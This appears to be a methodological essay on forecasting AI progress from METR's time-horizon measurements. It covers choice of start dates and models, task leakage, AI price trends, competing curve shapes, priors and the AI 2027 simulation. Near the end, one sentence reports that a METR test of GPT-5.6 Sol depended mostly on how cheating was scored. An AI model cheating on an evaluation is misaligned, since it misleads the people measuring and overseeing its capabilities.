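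| AI models released | Doubling time | 95% interval | Wait until 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | none published | 976 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 107 to 161 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | none published | 440 days | February 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates are 536 days apart. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were half the measured one, the date would move back by one doubling time, or 89 to 197 days depending on the trend. At the middle pace, the measured horizon would have to be wrong by a factor of 17 to move the date by 536 days.

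All three doubling times predate METR's March 2026 fix, and the fix probably lengthens them somewhat. As of 2 September 2026, the text of METR's chart page gave no newer doubling times, and METR had last added an AI model on 8 May. With the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports for the original chart, the date would be July 2027.

The argument for starting early is precision. For a straight line fitted to points with independent errors,

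standard error of the growth rate = s ÷ (√n × d)

where s is the typical scatter of the points around the line, n is the number of AI models and d is the standard deviation of their release dates. A later start date reduces both n and d. If the period shrinks to a third, the error triples even when the number of AI models stays the same.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that METR's trend is visible over several years but can't be distinguished from noise over shorter periods. The post compares GPT-4, released in March 2023, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable, yet METR's confidence intervals for the two models overlap substantially.

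The argument for fitting the trend only to recent data is that AI developers now work differently. Another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, defends the trend since 2024 and links its speed to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that has taken a growing share of computing budgets. METR's original study had suggested, from only six data points, that progress might have sped up in 2024, and the January revision strengthened the case. The LessWrong post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of the budget. So even someone who accepts the fast trend may have a reason not to extrapolate it several years ahead.

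Early results from 2026 favoured the later start dates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calculates that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February. Extending the 2019–2025 trend from Opus 4.5 would have given about 7 hours for that month, and extending the trend since 2024 would have given about 9. One noisy measurement cannot settle which trend is right, but it is evidence against the slowest of the three.

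Noise in the tasks is also unlikely to explain the whole difference between the doubling times. On METR's older task set, the interval for the full series was 162 to 223 days, which does not overlap with the 107 to 161 days for the newer set since 2023. The doubling time also gets shorter each time the start date moves later, as it would if growth had accelerated. In that case no single straight line fits the whole period, and choosing a late start date allows for the acceleration without including it in the forecasting model.

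For a threshold one or two years away, 2023 seems the best of the three start dates. METR published an interval for the estimate based on data since 2023, and it used the new task set to measure the AI models in that data. The full series relies on older measurements for everything before 2023, and the series since 2024 covers only about two years.

### Which AI models count as the frontier

Risk forecasts are usually about the most capable AI available, so it makes sense to leave out models that were well behind the leading ones when released. A small, cheap model released in 2025 may have the same horizon as a leading one from 2024. Including many such models adds data but lowers the recent end of the trend line.

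Analysts usually define the frontier as the AI models that set a record when they came out. METR counted 17 of the 33 AI models in its original data as state of the art, and 11 of the 14 that it measured again in January 2026. Records tend to overstate ability, because if METR tests three equally capable AI models, the one with the luckiest result is the most likely to set a record. This bias should be largest for recent AI models, whose measurements are the noisiest, and that makes the trend look steeper. Analysts can reduce the bias by including each leading developer's main releases, whether or not they set a record.

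The analyst also depends on which AI models METR has had time to test. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. It prioritises evaluations used to assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. In September 2026, the recent models without a measured time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Gaps at the end of a series matter more than gaps in the middle, because the points at either end have the most influence on the slope of the trend.

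Some gaps in the early part of the series are permanent. METR did not repeat its measurements for 19 of the original 33 AI models. Some were no longer publicly available, others would have needed significant changes to the software that lets them use tools, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. When a developer withdraws an AI model, nobody else can test it on new tasks, so the early part of the series remains based on the old ones.

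A rule for selecting AI models can also be unrelated to capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) used METR's data to project AI capabilities to 2030, but fitted its line only to the 10 of 32 available AI models with "gpt" in their names. The ten included four versions of GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. The rule left out every Claude model. It also left out OpenAI's o3, whose 50% horizon of 94 minutes on METR's older task set was about ten times GPT-4o's. The rule therefore selects neither the frontier models nor OpenAI's best ones.

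In this case, fitting the line to ten AI models instead of all 32 made little difference to the growth rate. The doubling time for the 80% horizon is about seven months for the ten models, and a separate table by O'Neill and colleagues gives 6.8 months for all 32, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 7.8. Ordinary uncertainty in the estimate matters more. Over the five years from the end of the data to the end of 2030, the two ends of that interval lead to horizons that differ by a factor of about five. Still, the chart shows all 32 models around the line, and only the supplementary information explains that the line was fitted to ten. Someone looking at the chart would probably take the other 22 points as part of the evidence for the line.

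### Which tasks supply the points

When METR replaced its task set in January 2026, the doubling time fitted to data since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one fitted to data since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. For the 4.97 doublings in the earlier example, the change in the since-2023 figure makes the forecast date almost six months earlier. The doubling time for the full series did not change, because METR had no new measurements of the earliest AI models and reused the old ones.

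The new tasks lowered the horizons of early AI models and raised those of recent ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which can easily happen when evaluators add tasks without a rigid selection rule. The sets of AI models also differ, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the new tasks.

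METR also moved its tests to different software, which changed some results even on identical tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR attributes a relatively small share of the overall change to the software. The new task set is still better for forecasting because it measures the most recent models more precisely. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times with the new tasks.

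Other analysts prefer a smaller set of tasks that AI models cannot have seen in training. Leaving out public tasks changes the time horizons of individual models, as with Opus 4.6, but tasks leaking into training data can also distort the slope of the trend. The number of METR's tasks in training data can only grow from earlier models to later ones, so any benefit from having seen them also grows over time and looks like progress.

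*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raised this problem in 2025. The contributor had written one of the tasks in HCAST, the largest of the three collections in METR's task set. Some HCAST tasks date from around the release of GPT-4o in 2024, when progress on the chart seemed to speed up. To see how much the forecast depended on tasks that might have leaked, the contributor rebuilt METR's analysis and reran it on only the fully private HCAST tasks. The forecast date for month-long tasks moved from before 2030 to mid-2039. When AI models older than GPT-4o were excluded, it moved from around 2028 to mid-2032.

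METR's researchers replied that the contributor had removed nearly all the statistical power. Only 32 of the 170 tasks were left, which increases the standard error by a factor of about √(170 ÷ 32), or 2.3. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 failed all 32 and therefore had no measurable horizon, so the series shrank from six years to two. Cutting the time span to a third triples the standard error, and the two effects together make it 6.9 times as large. When METR ran a similar analysis on the 2024–2025 trend, the 80% interval for the date spanned early 2026 to mid-2047.

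The problem was mostly that the easy tasks were missing. METR had written a separate set of very short tasks, called SWAA, so that it could measure early AI models at all. It never published these tasks, so they are private too, but the contributor had excluded them along with everything else outside HCAST. When METR put them back, it got a doubling time of roughly eight months and a date close to the original study's, though with much wider error bars.

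The contributor then corrected the post. With the short tasks included, the dates became mid-2030 for all AI models and mid-2029 for those released since GPT-4o. The correction also replaced a threshold of 730 hours, a full calendar month, with METR's 167 working hours. At 196.5 days per doubling, the lower threshold makes the date about 14 months earlier, though the contributor thought the change hardly mattered.

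So the nine-year delay was mostly an artefact. In the corrected version, the contributor found that private tasks delay the date by half a year on the full series and by two years on the series since GPT-4o. One would expect a larger delay for recent AI models if tasks had leaked into training data, but with so few tasks the difference could equally be chance. METR would have liked 170 private tasks, but it had already spent over $150,000 on timing people, and good tasks are expensive to make. A forecaster who worries about leaks would do better to keep the private short tasks and accept wide error bars than to drop everything doubtful and trust the resulting date.

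The contributor also left out every task whose length METR had estimated rather than measured, and the dates hardly changed. This may be because most of these tasks were too hard for any AI model to complete, so errors in their estimated lengths had little effect. Such errors may matter more now, because leading AI models succeed at many long tasks and METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

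### The same choices in AI prices

These problems also affect estimates of how fast AI prices are falling. Some risk forecasts depend on how quickly a dangerous capability will become affordable, and the published estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper on the cost of running AI models, cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. The paper notes that such trends matter for predicting who will have access to state-of-the-art AI.

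The research organisation Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching fixed levels of performance fell on six benchmarks. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

Much of this range is associated with the trend's start date. Epoch's table of fitted prices covers 21 combinations of benchmark and performance level, with a median decline of close to 50-fold a year. The median is about 36-fold for the 16 trends that begin before 2024 and about 700-fold for the five that begin in 2024. Those five each cover less than nine months and involve higher levels of performance, so the table cannot show whether prices began to fall faster or whether newer capabilities always get cheaper quickly at first. Epoch AI is less sure that the fastest declines will last.

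The choice of AI models can even reverse a price trend. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold decline, from $60 per million tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process) for GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. This compares the leading AI model of its time with one of the cheaper models of a later generation. The same data include OpenAI's o1-pro at $150, and a line from GPT-3 to o1-pro would show prices rising. The paper separates flagship, mid-range and economy AI models and finds sharply different trends.

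The price index in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much an estimated trend can depend on a few months of data. The index estimates how AI prices changed for a constant level of capability. It compares prices within a window of consecutive months, moves the window forward one month at a time and joins the results. Zhu, an economist, calculated one series for the price per token and another for the price per completed task, which also depends on how many tokens an AI model uses.

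In the first version, of September 2026, a 7-month window showed the price per token falling by about 40% a year and the price per task rising by about 60%. With a 13-month window, the price per task fell faster than the price per token. Zhu did not treat this reversal as evidence, because the longer window left only five monthly changes and Zhu had decided in advance to require at least twelve. A longer window leaves fewer changes because it takes longer to produce its first result.

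A later revision withdrew the result from the 7-month window as well. In the revised figures, the price per task more than doubles each year with the short window and falls by 38% a year with the long one. Both uncertainty intervals include zero change. The main reason is that the data contain only one measurement of each AI model's token use, from July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month.

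The estimated decline in the price per token also depends on which months are included. Zhu first reported a decline of 52% a year up to August 2026, but the August prices came from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archived copies. Among the 203 AI models with a price in both July and August, the median change was zero, so the sudden fall in August came from the change of source. Ending the series in July reduces the decline to 40% a year, and starting it one month later reduces it to 35%. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the total decline.

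### Choosing the data before seeing the result

An analyst who has tried several windows can usually find a good reason for choosing the one that gave the most striking answer. Readers can't observe this directly, but they can look for signs of it. A start date exactly where the trend line bends is suspicious if the analyst gives no reason from outside the data, such as a change in how developers train AI. A result is also suspicious if it changes a lot when the window moves by a month or one AI model is left out. Other warning signs are unexplained exclusions and a window that differs from the one the analyst used in earlier work.

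A filter that depends on the result is harder to spot. To make a chart comparing growth in different aspects of AI, O'Neill and colleagues fitted exponential curves to 298 series. They kept the 158 with a positive doubling time, a reasonably good fit and a fairly narrow interval, and chose 12 of them to display. This excluded any series that shrank or fluctuated. The chart can therefore show how fast some things are growing, but not how common exponential growth is. The paper's statement that AI is growing exponentially "across multiple dimensions" should be accompanied by the number of series that failed the filter.

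The usual safeguard is to write the rule down first. Zhu registered the analysis plan after fixing the data set and before estimating anything. The plan started the price series in the first month with data from at least three providers, and a public log lists every departure from it. For a time-horizon forecast, a comparable rule could state:

- which AI models count, for example the main releases of a fixed list of developers;
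- where the series starts, for example with the first AI model measured on the current task set;
- the shortest acceptable period, for example one at least as long as the forecast looks ahead;
- how many AI models and tasks must remain after any exclusion;
- what the analyst will do when new measurements arrive.

METR's chart is so well known that any forecaster now choosing a start date for the trend has already seen the result. A forecaster can still justify the start date with a reason that would also apply if the trend had turned out slower, and commit to using the same rule for the next update. Readers will then notice if the start date moves every time a new AI model appears.

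Analysts sometimes find a real fault in the data only after seeing the result. Zhu's decision to drop August is a good example of how to handle this. The reason concerned the source of the prices, Zhu could check it with AI models present in both months, and the revision still reports the longer window for comparison. The change also made the headline result less dramatic, which is mildly reassuring.

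A rule set in advance stops an analyst from choosing the data to get a preferred result, but it cannot make up for a lack of data. Zhu chose the 7-month window by such a rule and still had to withdraw the result.

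## Choosing the shape of the trend

After choosing the data, a forecaster has to decide what kind of curve to extend. METR extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which assumes the time horizon will keep doubling at a constant pace. Other curves fit the existing measurements about as well. Some reach a one-month horizon more than a year before METR's line does, and others never reach it.

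### Three families of curves

Under exponential growth, the doubling time D stays the same:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t ÷ D)

Here h₀ is the initial horizon. The horizon eventually reaches any threshold, however high, and each doubling takes the same amount of time.

Growth is superexponential if the doubling time shrinks. In a simple version, each doubling takes a fraction r of the time that the previous one took, so that

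time for n doublings = D × (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r)

where D is now the length of the first doubling. However large n is, the total never exceeds D ÷ (1 − r), so the horizon becomes infinite by a definite date. That is less absurd than it sounds. Kwa and colleagues point out that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon, since no task would be too long for it. Milder versions, such as a squared term added to the logarithmic trend, keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity.

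S-shaped growth starts out like an exponential and then levels off:

h(t) = γ ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t*)))

The ceiling is γ, and k sets how steep the curve is. The date t* is the inflection point, when the horizon is half the ceiling and is growing fastest in hours per month. AI models never reach a threshold above the ceiling unless some new technology raises the ceiling.

The table shows what shrinking doubling times do to a forecast that starts from o3's 110 minutes, with a first doubling of 207 days.

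| Each doubling is shorter than the last by | Wait until 167 hours | Wait until 2,000 hours | Horizon becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 1,347 days | 2,089 days | never |
| 10% | 1,027 days | 1,355 days | 2,070 days |
| 20% | 793 days | 926 days | 1,035 days |

One of METR's researchers later explained that the 2025 study made no superexponential forecast because such a forecast would have depended almost entirely on assuming a number like 10% or 20%.

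### Why early data fit all of them

If an exponential and an S-curve start out together, the gap between them follows a simple rule:

exponential ÷ S-curve = 1 + 2^n

where n counts doublings of the exponential since the inflection point and is negative before it. Three doublings before the inflection, the exponential is only 12.5% higher. At the inflection it is twice as high, and two doublings later it is five times as high. For comparison, the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate, even on the improved task set. An analyst looking at one new AI model could therefore mistake an S-curve at its inflection for an exponential with an unlucky measurement. The bend becomes obvious only a doubling or two later, which is 7 to 14 months at the long-run pace.

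Acceleration is just as hard to see early on. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the accelerating curve finishes its first three doublings 60 days before the exponential does. At that point its horizon is about 22% higher than the exponential's, well within the error of a single measurement.

Kwa and colleagues chose the exponential because it fits very well with only two parameters (R² of at least 0.96), while a straight line in hours and a hyperbola both fit badly. With only 11 frontier AI models, they thought extra parameters would mostly fit noise. This is a good reason to start with the simplest curve that works. But a high R² only shows that the curve follows past data closely, and an S-curve that has not yet started to level off would fit about as well.

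### What METR's sensitivity analysis varied

METR's 2025 study examined how much noise in the data could shift the forecast date of a one-month horizon. For each source of noise, Kwa and colleagues randomly altered the data 10,000 times, refitted the trend and recorded the new date. They resampled the tasks, the runs and the AI models. They also varied the weighting of task families and the strength of the regularisation, and multiplied task lengths by random factors matching the spread of human times. The central date of mid-2029 and the two-year interval come from these refits. The paper gives the end of the range as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another.

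The interval is fairly narrow because the analysis gives a low probability to doubling times much longer than eight months. But every perturbation fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, so the analysis measures how precisely the data determine the slope of that line, assuming a line is the right shape.

The forecast's error range leaves out future changes in the trend and any mismatch between the tasks and real work, which often involves other people, scarce resources and changing conditions. Kwa and colleagues expect that training AI models to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would more likely speed up growth, and that limits on scaling computing power could slow it down. A change in the trend or a mismatch with real work could each move the forecast date by more than the noise does.

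### An S-curve through the same data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged the exponential trend in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, using METR's own measurements. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 AI models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The fitted curve has its inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth in hours per month peaked eight months before the paper was published.

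Ge and colleagues contrast this with METR's position, which they describe as an estimate that the inflection lies far in the future. In the current version of its paper, METR makes the weaker claim that the early part of an S-curve looks very similar to an exponential, and that without any sign of levelling off it is "essentially impossible" to predict a plateau. Ge and colleagues also accept that data alone cannot rule out either shape, so the two sides disagree more about whether the data already showed a bend than about the method.

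The evidence for a bend was thin because only three of the 15 AI models (Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) came out after the estimated inflection date.

### Errors in minutes or in doublings

The location of the bend also depends on how the analyst measures a curve's error. Both teams minimised squared errors, but Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR used its logarithm. This means that a miss of 20 minutes counts the same for every AI model in Ge and colleagues' fit, as does a miss by a factor of two in METR's.

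Suppose four successive AI models have horizons of 2, 10, 50 and 150 minutes. Curve A is an exponential that quadruples at each step. Curve B rises more slowly and matches the last two horizons exactly.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 2 | 10 | 50 | 150 | | |
| Curve A | 3 | 12 | 48 | 192 | 1,773 | 0.54 |
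| Curve B | 8 | 20 | 50 | 150 | 136 | 5.00 |

Curve B fits 13 times better when error is measured in minutes, but curve A fits nine times better when it is measured in doublings. Curve A misses the last of the four AI models by 42 minutes, which accounts for more than 99% of its error in minutes. Curve B overestimates the first AI model's horizon by a factor of four, but this adds only 36 points to its error in minutes.

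Logarithms suit these data better than minutes. Least squares works best when the measurement errors are about the same size everywhere, and METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, which makes them about the same size on a log scale. An error of one minute is negligible for GPT-5 but is 30 times GPT-2's two-second horizon. The longest horizons have the largest errors in minutes, so fitting in minutes gives the most influence to the least certain values.

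Fitting in minutes gives more weight to recent AI models, which is useful if AI development changed in 2024, because those models would then be more informative than GPT-2. But this amounts to choosing a late start date without saying so, and readers could judge an explicit start date more easily.

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve because they fitted it to minimise this error, while METR's curve minimises a different one. The measure can be misleading. They also fitted a more flexible exponential, which could have reproduced METR's curve almost exactly, but its error was 2,875. This was more than eight times the error of METR's simpler curve, because they had fitted the flexible one to the passes and fails on individual tasks.

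### Two technologies, two S-curves

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for why growth could look exponential and then stop. They suggest that one S-curve describes the underlying language models and another describes reasoning, which means training AI models to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced this kind of training in September 2024. Their forecasting model multiplies the two:

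horizon = γ₁ × base(d) × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning(d))

where d is the release date, base and reasoning are S-curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For AI models without reasoning, the last term is zero.

Because the two parts multiply, their growth rates add. As the base levels off, a rapid rise in reasoning can keep the total growing at roughly the old pace. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection, grows at a gradually falling rate until the last one, and then levels off. On this account, the long exponential trend came from a series of breakthroughs and will continue only if new ones arrive.

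The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. The reasoning inflection point, which is the one that matters here, is exactly a year later than that of the single S-curve, although both fits use the same 15 AI models. Forecasters who expect growth to level off therefore still have to choose how to model the levelling off.

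Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that their two-component version has more parameters than METR's line. They call the comparison of errors unfair because the curves minimise different quantities. They also acknowledge that their assumption that the base and reasoning components multiply is plausible but unproven, and that real progress has more than two components. They present their work as an alternative to exponential growth and consider both plausible. The machine-learning conference ICML later listed the paper under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, with an abstract that still places the inflection in the past.

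### The ceiling against later measurements

The single S-curve predicts a ceiling on time horizons, which later AI models can test. The paper's text doesn't give the ceiling's value, but it must be twice the curve's height at the inflection point. On METR's older task set, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 137 minutes in August. If the curve passes close to both, its height at the June inflection point was between those values, and the ceiling is between about 3 and 4.5 hours.

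Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last AI model in the series, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same task set. That result alone is weak evidence, because its confidence interval starts at 1 hour 49 minutes. METR then measured time horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the preprint, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

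These two measurements come from the newer task set, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% higher than on the older one. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same percentage gives seven hours at most. METR's strictest corrections for noisy task lengths and public tasks would bring Opus 4.6 below that. But for the S-curve to hold, the same corrections would also have to cut Mythos Preview's horizon, which is at least 16 hours, by more than half.

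The measurements therefore rule out a ceiling of a few hours with an inflection in June 2025. They do not rule out S-curves in general, because an analyst can always fit one with a higher ceiling and a later inflection. They also do not confirm METR's long-run exponential, which would have put the February 2026 horizon at about 7 hours.

They also hardly test the two-component version, which departs from the exponential only after July 2026. METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol came too early to distinguish the two, and its result depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating.

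Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), a published reply, puts the Wharton S-curve first in a list of premature S-curves. The list also includes official forecasters' repeated predictions that growth in solar power was about to level off, and similar United Nations projections for falling birth rates. Alexander argues that all exponential growth must end, but not necessarily when someone analyses it. The list contains only cases in which people predicted levelling off too early, so it cannot show how often that happens compared with extrapolating for too long.

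### Four curves that fit equally well

Better statistics are unlikely to identify the right shape for the trend, as Moss shows in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. This Bayesian reanalysis, which also found the tenfold gap between two definitions of the 80% horizon, estimates task difficulty, the ability of the AI models and the growth of ability over time together, so its forecast includes the uncertainty in each horizon. METR's two-stage method treats the horizons as known when it fits the trend, and uses bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty.

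Moss fitted four growth curves to the data from METR's newer task set, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Ability is measured on a scale similar to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means the horizon in hours grows exponentially.

| Growth of ability | Parameters | What it implies for the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Exponential growth |
| Quadratic | 3 | Superexponential growth |
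| Power law | 3 | Slower or faster than exponential (faster, once fitted) |
| Saturating | 4 | Growth towards a ceiling |

The curves had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.067. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, counted as 0 or 1. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always predicts 50% scores 0.25. Moss also compared how much probability each curve gave to results left out of the fit. On a logarithmic scale, these scores differed by at most about 6 points, which is small for a data set with thousands of runs.

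The curves diverge when extended beyond the data. The saturating curve almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while the other three always reach it eventually. Some forecasters use a much higher threshold, 125 years of human work, for a fully automated programmer. The exponential curve gives a date for reaching it about 1.7 years later than an equal mix of the two accelerating curves does.

A METR researcher objected that including measurements back to 2019 would favour the exponential or a slightly faster curve. When Moss added them, the predictive scores became even closer, differing by at most about 3 points. The older AI models introduce a visible kink, though, that none of the smooth curves follows well.

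The similar Brier scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because Moss lets each AI model lie above or below the growth curve. The prediction for a task therefore depends mainly on how that AI model did on other tasks, and hardly at all on the curve. A harder test is to hide the later AI models' results and predict them from those of the earlier models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight curves predicted four measures of capability, including the logarithm of METR's time horizons. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for AI models with reasoning and one for those without. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.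 Several continuously accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

This is better evidence that growth sped up than that it will keep speeding up. The test barely distinguishes two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which imply a single jump to a faster exponential, from a hyperbola, which implies an infinite horizon within a finite time. None of the eight curves levels off, so the test provides no evidence about S-curves. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on them. The fourth, an index of machine-learning tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

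Epoch AI attributes the recent growth to reasoning, as do Ge and colleagues. Epoch AI treats reasoning as the start of a steeper linear trend, whereas Ge and colleagues treat it as a one-time boost that will run out. The data up to early 2026 fit both accounts.

### What priors do when the data cannot decide

A prior is the probability that a forecaster gives to a hypothesis before seeing the data. Bayes' rule for two curves is

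odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data under curve A ÷ probability under curve B)

If both curves fit about equally well, the last factor is close to 1 and the forecaster's initial weights barely change. Suppose the chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2028 is 95% under superexponential growth, 80% under exponential growth and 5% under an S-curve. A forecaster who gives these shapes weights of 30%, 50% and 20% arrives at 70%. Another forecaster could agree with the first on every measurement but use weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, and arrive at 37%.

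Priors also matter within a single family. The data can rule out ceilings below the horizons that AI models have already reached, but they contain almost no information about ceilings far above those horizons. When a fitted S-curve nearly always levels off below a one-month horizon, that probably reflects the prior for the ceiling as much as METR's results. Moss let AI coding assistants choose the priors and judged their choices reasonable. That is probably harmless for describing the past, but a forecast that depends on the ceiling needs a separate justification for its prior.

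For a forecaster who knows nothing about the process, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, which predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its simplest form,

chance that the trend changes within s years = s ÷ (T + s)

where T is the trend's age. Counting from 2019, AI progress has a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of changing within two. This is a useful check on anyone who expects a plateau next year without giving a reason. But the answer depends on when the trend began. If the last change was the arrival of reasoning in 2024, T is about two years and the chance rises to 50%. The law is also silent about direction, so the change could be a further acceleration.

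### When theory can settle the shape

Knowing how a process works can give a better forecast than a default rule. Epidemiologists can predict that an epidemic will level off because they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people are left to infect. Alexander's other example is the airspeed record, where an engineer could have calculated that ramjets reach their limit at around 3,500 km/h. In both cases the ceiling comes from something measurable separately from the trend. Ge and colleagues have no such measurement for reasoning, so their ceiling comes only from the curve they are trying to justify.

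The main theoretical argument for superexponential growth concerns very long tasks. An AI model that could reliably do anything that takes a person ten years could probably also do tasks that take 160 years. The longer tasks require few additional skills, so the four doublings from 10 to 160 years should come quickly. However, METR defines a task's length by how long successful human attempts take, and most attempts at such long tasks fail. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but that doesn't make it a task that mathematicians can generally do in seven years. An AI model could match people at everything and still fail at most tasks of that kind, which would keep its measured horizon finite. Even if the argument is right, the acceleration could begin at a horizon of a day or a decade.

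Theory about the inputs to AI progress is more useful for forecasts of the next few years, because outsiders can estimate how many data centres companies are building and what they cost. If spending on computing power cannot keep growing at its current rate, growth in horizons should slow unless better algorithms or automated research make up for it. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a forecaster can estimate them separately, which is impossible with a single fitted curve.

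## Turning a trend into an arrival date by simulation

One growth rate and one threshold give one date. A forecaster who is unsure of both, and who expects growth to change along the way, needs a method that can handle many possible values at once. The usual choice is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats one calculation thousands of times with different inputs:

1. Give each uncertain parameter a probability distribution.
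2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Run the growth equations forward until capability crosses the threshold, and record the date.
4. Repeat, then read the median and the range from the recorded dates.

The forecast probability of arrival before a given date is the share of simulation runs that cross the threshold before that date. More runs make this share more precise, but they don't improve the input distributions, which often come from a forecaster's judgement.

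### The AI 2027 timelines model

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The simulation supporting it is a useful case because its code is public and a critic has examined it in detail. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used this simulation to estimate when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies at that speed for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

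The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend. Each run has seven steps.

1. Start from 15 minutes, METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This value is the same in every run.
2. Draw the 80% horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median is 10 years of human work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's is 1.5 months, with a range from 16 hours to two years.
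3. Draw the current doubling time, with a median of about 4.5 months and a range from 2.5 to 9.
4. Draw the shape of growth. Lifland gives 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% more.
5. Calculate how long the doublings take, and add a delay for making the AI fast and cheap enough. The median delay is four months.
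6. Shorten the wait to allow for AI speeding up AI research.
7. Subtract about a month, because companies may have better AI internally than they have released.

Much of this simulation depends on judgement. Lifland thinks an AI that could do six months of real work would be enough. He raised the requirement to 10 years on METR's tasks because those tasks are tidier than real projects and the people METR timed were neither the best in their field nor familiar with the code. That adjustment adds 4.3 doublings, or 19 months at 4.5 months per doubling.

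Step six measures progress in months at the 2024 pace. Half of progress comes from computing power, which keeps growing at the same pace, and half from better algorithms, whose development AI speeds up by a multiplier m. The overall pace is therefore (1 + m) ÷ 2 times the 2024 pace. Lifland's median for m is about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives.

The table follows two runs with every parameter at Lifland's median. It leaves out a slowdown that the code adds after 2029.

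| | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings from 15 minutes to 10 years of work | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Progress needed, including the delay for cost and speed | 77 months | 41 months |
| Calendar time once AI speeds up research | 40 months | 21 months |
| Superhuman coder arrives | July 2028 | December 2026 |

Lifland's full simulation gives a median of August 2027, between the two dates, and an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. The shape of growth also determines how much the required horizon matters. Replacing Lifland's 10-year horizon with Jurkovic's 1.5-month horizon removes 28 months of progress from the exponential run but only about 8 months from the superexponential one.

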